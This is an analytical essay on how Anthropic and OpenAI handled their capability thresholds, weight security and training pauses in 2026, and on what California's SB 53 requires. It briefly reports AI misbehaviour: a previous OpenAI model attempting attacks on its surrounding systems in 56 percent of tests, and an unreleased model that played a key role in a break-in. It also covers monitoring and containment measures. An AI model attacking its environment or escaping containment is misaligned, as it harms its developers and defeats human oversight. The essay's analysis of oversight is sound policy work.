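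In April Anthropic clarified that the pace of AI progress had to double to meet the threshold, and that doubling researchers' productivity was not enough. In July it also excluded cases where AI does much of the work but overall progress stays level or slows. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut growth from 9-fold a year to 3-fold, but AI research kept it at 9-fold. AI would have doubled the rate of progress compared with no AI help, since 9-fold growth is two successive 3-fold gains, yet the model would not meet the threshold.

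Anthropic explained that such a trend might well continue at the same pace, whereas it wanted the threshold to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic's reasoning is fair for judging the danger inside the company, but it is less useful for deciding how well to guard the weights. A state that stole the model might not be as short of chips as Anthropic, and could use it to produce the acceleration that Anthropic didn't see.

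The July change took effect one week before the cut-off date for the August Risk Report. Mowshowitz found the new research wording harder to follow but acceptable. Mowshowitz's broader criticism was that if a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, Anthropic or any other frontier company will change the threshold or find a way to ignore the crossing. Mowshowitz objected that a commitment is only worth having if the company keeps it when it would prefer not to. Mowshowitz also expected the companies to act when a model was clearly dangerous but technically below the threshold, and thought that both had recently made good decisions about releases.

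Anthropic announced in November that it had met the revised research threshold, which is good evidence that it had not rewritten the definition to avoid ever crossing it. But by then, crossing the threshold no longer obliged Anthropic to have any particular level of security, so the announcement committed it to much less than it would have under version 2.2.

### Model 2

Model 2, the internal model in Anthropic's August report, is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. According to Axios, staff used both models heavily for coding, agentic tasks and generating data. Anthropic said it often trains exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to release. By that account, the company wasn't holding Model 2 back until its safeguards were ready. Mowshowitz suggested other possible reasons for not releasing it, including that it was specialised for internal work or too dangerous to sell.

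Anthropic's strongest disclosed model was on the company's own systems, behind controls that were not designed to stop a state that targeted the company. The public learned about the model on 14 August, from a report that covered the period up to 15 July. A recruited employee could have told a foreign government much earlier.

Keeping the model private did not slow Anthropic down, because the company was also using it for research. ChrisGPT, an AI analyst, complained to Axios that if rivals slowed their work and Anthropic did not pause internally, Anthropic would probably reach human-level general AI first. Anthropic answered the charge that it had fitted the research threshold to Model 2 by saying that the model could not yet replace its researchers and that the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. METR was unsure whether the July models had already crossed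 the threshold, which shows how much Anthropic's defence depended on judgement.

### Astra and the halt at Critical

In its framework, OpenAI promised to halt at the Critical threshold until it had specified suitable controls. The first test of that promise came on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. The company changed its security, development work and release plans, but did not stop everything.

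OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists new controls, including stronger protection and encryption for model weights, isolated test environments, and limits on network access. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

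Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave more detail. For two weeks, the company had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, and many Astra workloads remained paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems. Smaller runs continued. The company said that the security work had caused great cost and delay, and that monitoring alone added about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

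OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, ending the longest publicly described stop. Four days later, on 1 September, it announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, a finding that was supposed to require a stop. The charge against OpenAI is that it replaced a promised halt with a partial slowdown, and ended the slowdown under a standard that nobody outside the company could read. OpenAI answered that it had put new safety and security requirements in place before the run resumed, and that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. Because OpenAI sets the standard itself, the charge and its answer can both be true.

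Theft played a small part in the published case for release. OpenAI named malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself as the two routes to severe harm it had to cover. It reported two improvements over the previous model, neither of which would matter to someone who had stolen the weights. Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests in a set of attempts to get round its restrictions, up from 59 percent. In tests designed to elicit attacks on the surrounding systems, Astra made no attempts, while the previous model attempted them 56 percent of the time.

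Some of the August work should still make theft harder. OpenAI removed shared services that might be vulnerable, reduced employees' and programs' standing privileges, and arranged its networks so that a single break-in would not open a route to the internet. After the Hugging Face break-in, it did much of this to keep its own models from getting out, but closing those routes also blocks hackers from using them. These changes do less to stop an administrator whom a state has bribed. OpenAI did not say which attackers the stronger weight protections should stop.

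Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI took the more severe step of deactivating another model, unnamed and unreleased, that had played a key role in the break-in. A deactivated model cannot do further damage itself, but its weights remain worth stealing as long as a copy exists.

### The training delay of November 2026

Postponing the training of a future model does more than any other response to prevent its theft, and Anthropic announced such a delay on 30 November 2026. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the explanation given by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The company had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, "primarily" to improve the security of the next model's weights and its alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision.

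News reports partly confused the pretraining delay with other delays. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described the six weeks as a delay to a release. Johnson also quoted Amodei on two separate decisions, to hold back the general release of new models until the misuse filters improved, and to limit the internal use of a frontier model while staff strengthened monitoring. Of the three measures, only the pretraining delay leaves no weights to steal, because the other two apply to models whose weights already exist.

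According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It had tightened its internal security and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. The delay was a real competitive disadvantage, since Amodei thought that leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem to mind, and the shares rose about 7 percent.

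Appendix A probably did not require the delay. Anthropic had declared its research threshold met, but Amodei's remark about rivals hardly suggests there was clear evidence that none would soon catch up. Anthropic therefore seems to have chosen a delay that its policy no longer requires, which is evidence against the view that a company will never slow down without a binding promise.

In this case Anthropic raised the standard. Amodei wrote that it would require stronger security than it had at the time. But the published passage did not specify a RAND level, an attacker or a test, so outsiders will not be able to tell in January whether Anthropic has met the standard or only decided that it has waited long enough. In six weeks Anthropic could remove exceptions to existing controls, tighten the limits on outgoing data and reduce the number of people with access, but it could not build a secure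 data centre or vet its whole workforce. Unless Anthropic extends the delay, training will begin about six months before the July 2027 target for its main security improvements.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pause was "safety-washing", suggesting that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and be using its computers for the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause after such a public statement. Outside evaluators could give a better answer. Johnson reported that some, including METR, now work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, so they could confirm whether Anthropic had changed its training schedule, if it lets them publish the finding.

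In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei continued to reject a general halt as infeasible and undesirable. Nolan reported a narrower proposal, a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Such a wait would slow the path to more dangerous models, but the developer would have to protect the new model's weights from the first day because they would already exist.

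### What SB 53 adds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from theft and tampering by insiders and outsiders, but the law sets no minimum level of security.

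A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance, except reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer may amend its framework at any time without approval, but if the change is material, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

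Suppose a company's framework promises SL4 security for any model that can automate research, and on 1 March the company finds that it has such a model but only SL3 security. If it carries on without changing the framework, it is breaking the law. If it changes "we will have SL4" to "we will work towards SL4" the same day, and publishes the new text with its reasons by 31 March, it is probably within the law from then on. It might still be liable for training the model under the old text.

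The penalty is also small compared with the cost of a pause. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in about $1.15 billion in six weeks, and one maximum fine would be less than 0.1 percent of that. The risk of a public lawsuit may matter more to such a company than the fine.

SB 53 may not cover Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy at all. A footnote to version 3.4 says that Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its own sense and handles requirements such as SB 53's in separate compliance frameworks. Breaking a promise in the policy would therefore clearly break the law only if the promise also appeared in Anthropic's SB 53 framework. Even if the whole policy counted, the attorney general could not easily enforce SL4, because Anthropic only recommends it. OpenAI's promise to halt at Critical would be easier to enforce if it is part of OpenAI's SB 53 framework, although a court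 would still have to decide what counts as a halt.

SB 53 thus gives companies a reason to promise less, because a firm pledge, unlike a recommendation, creates a liability. Its best feature for deferred pledges is that a company must at least publish its reasons if it weakens a promise as its model approaches the threshold. The company also may not mislead anyone about the risk when it does so.

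Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, but the law counts stolen weights as such an incident only if the theft results in death or injury. A developer would not have to report that an intelligence service had secretly copied a model and used it for research. Amodei has proposed much stronger federal rules. Johnson reported that one option would block companies from training or deploying new models until they had developed matching security safeguards, and that a federal centre, rather than the developer, could decide when a pause was necessary.
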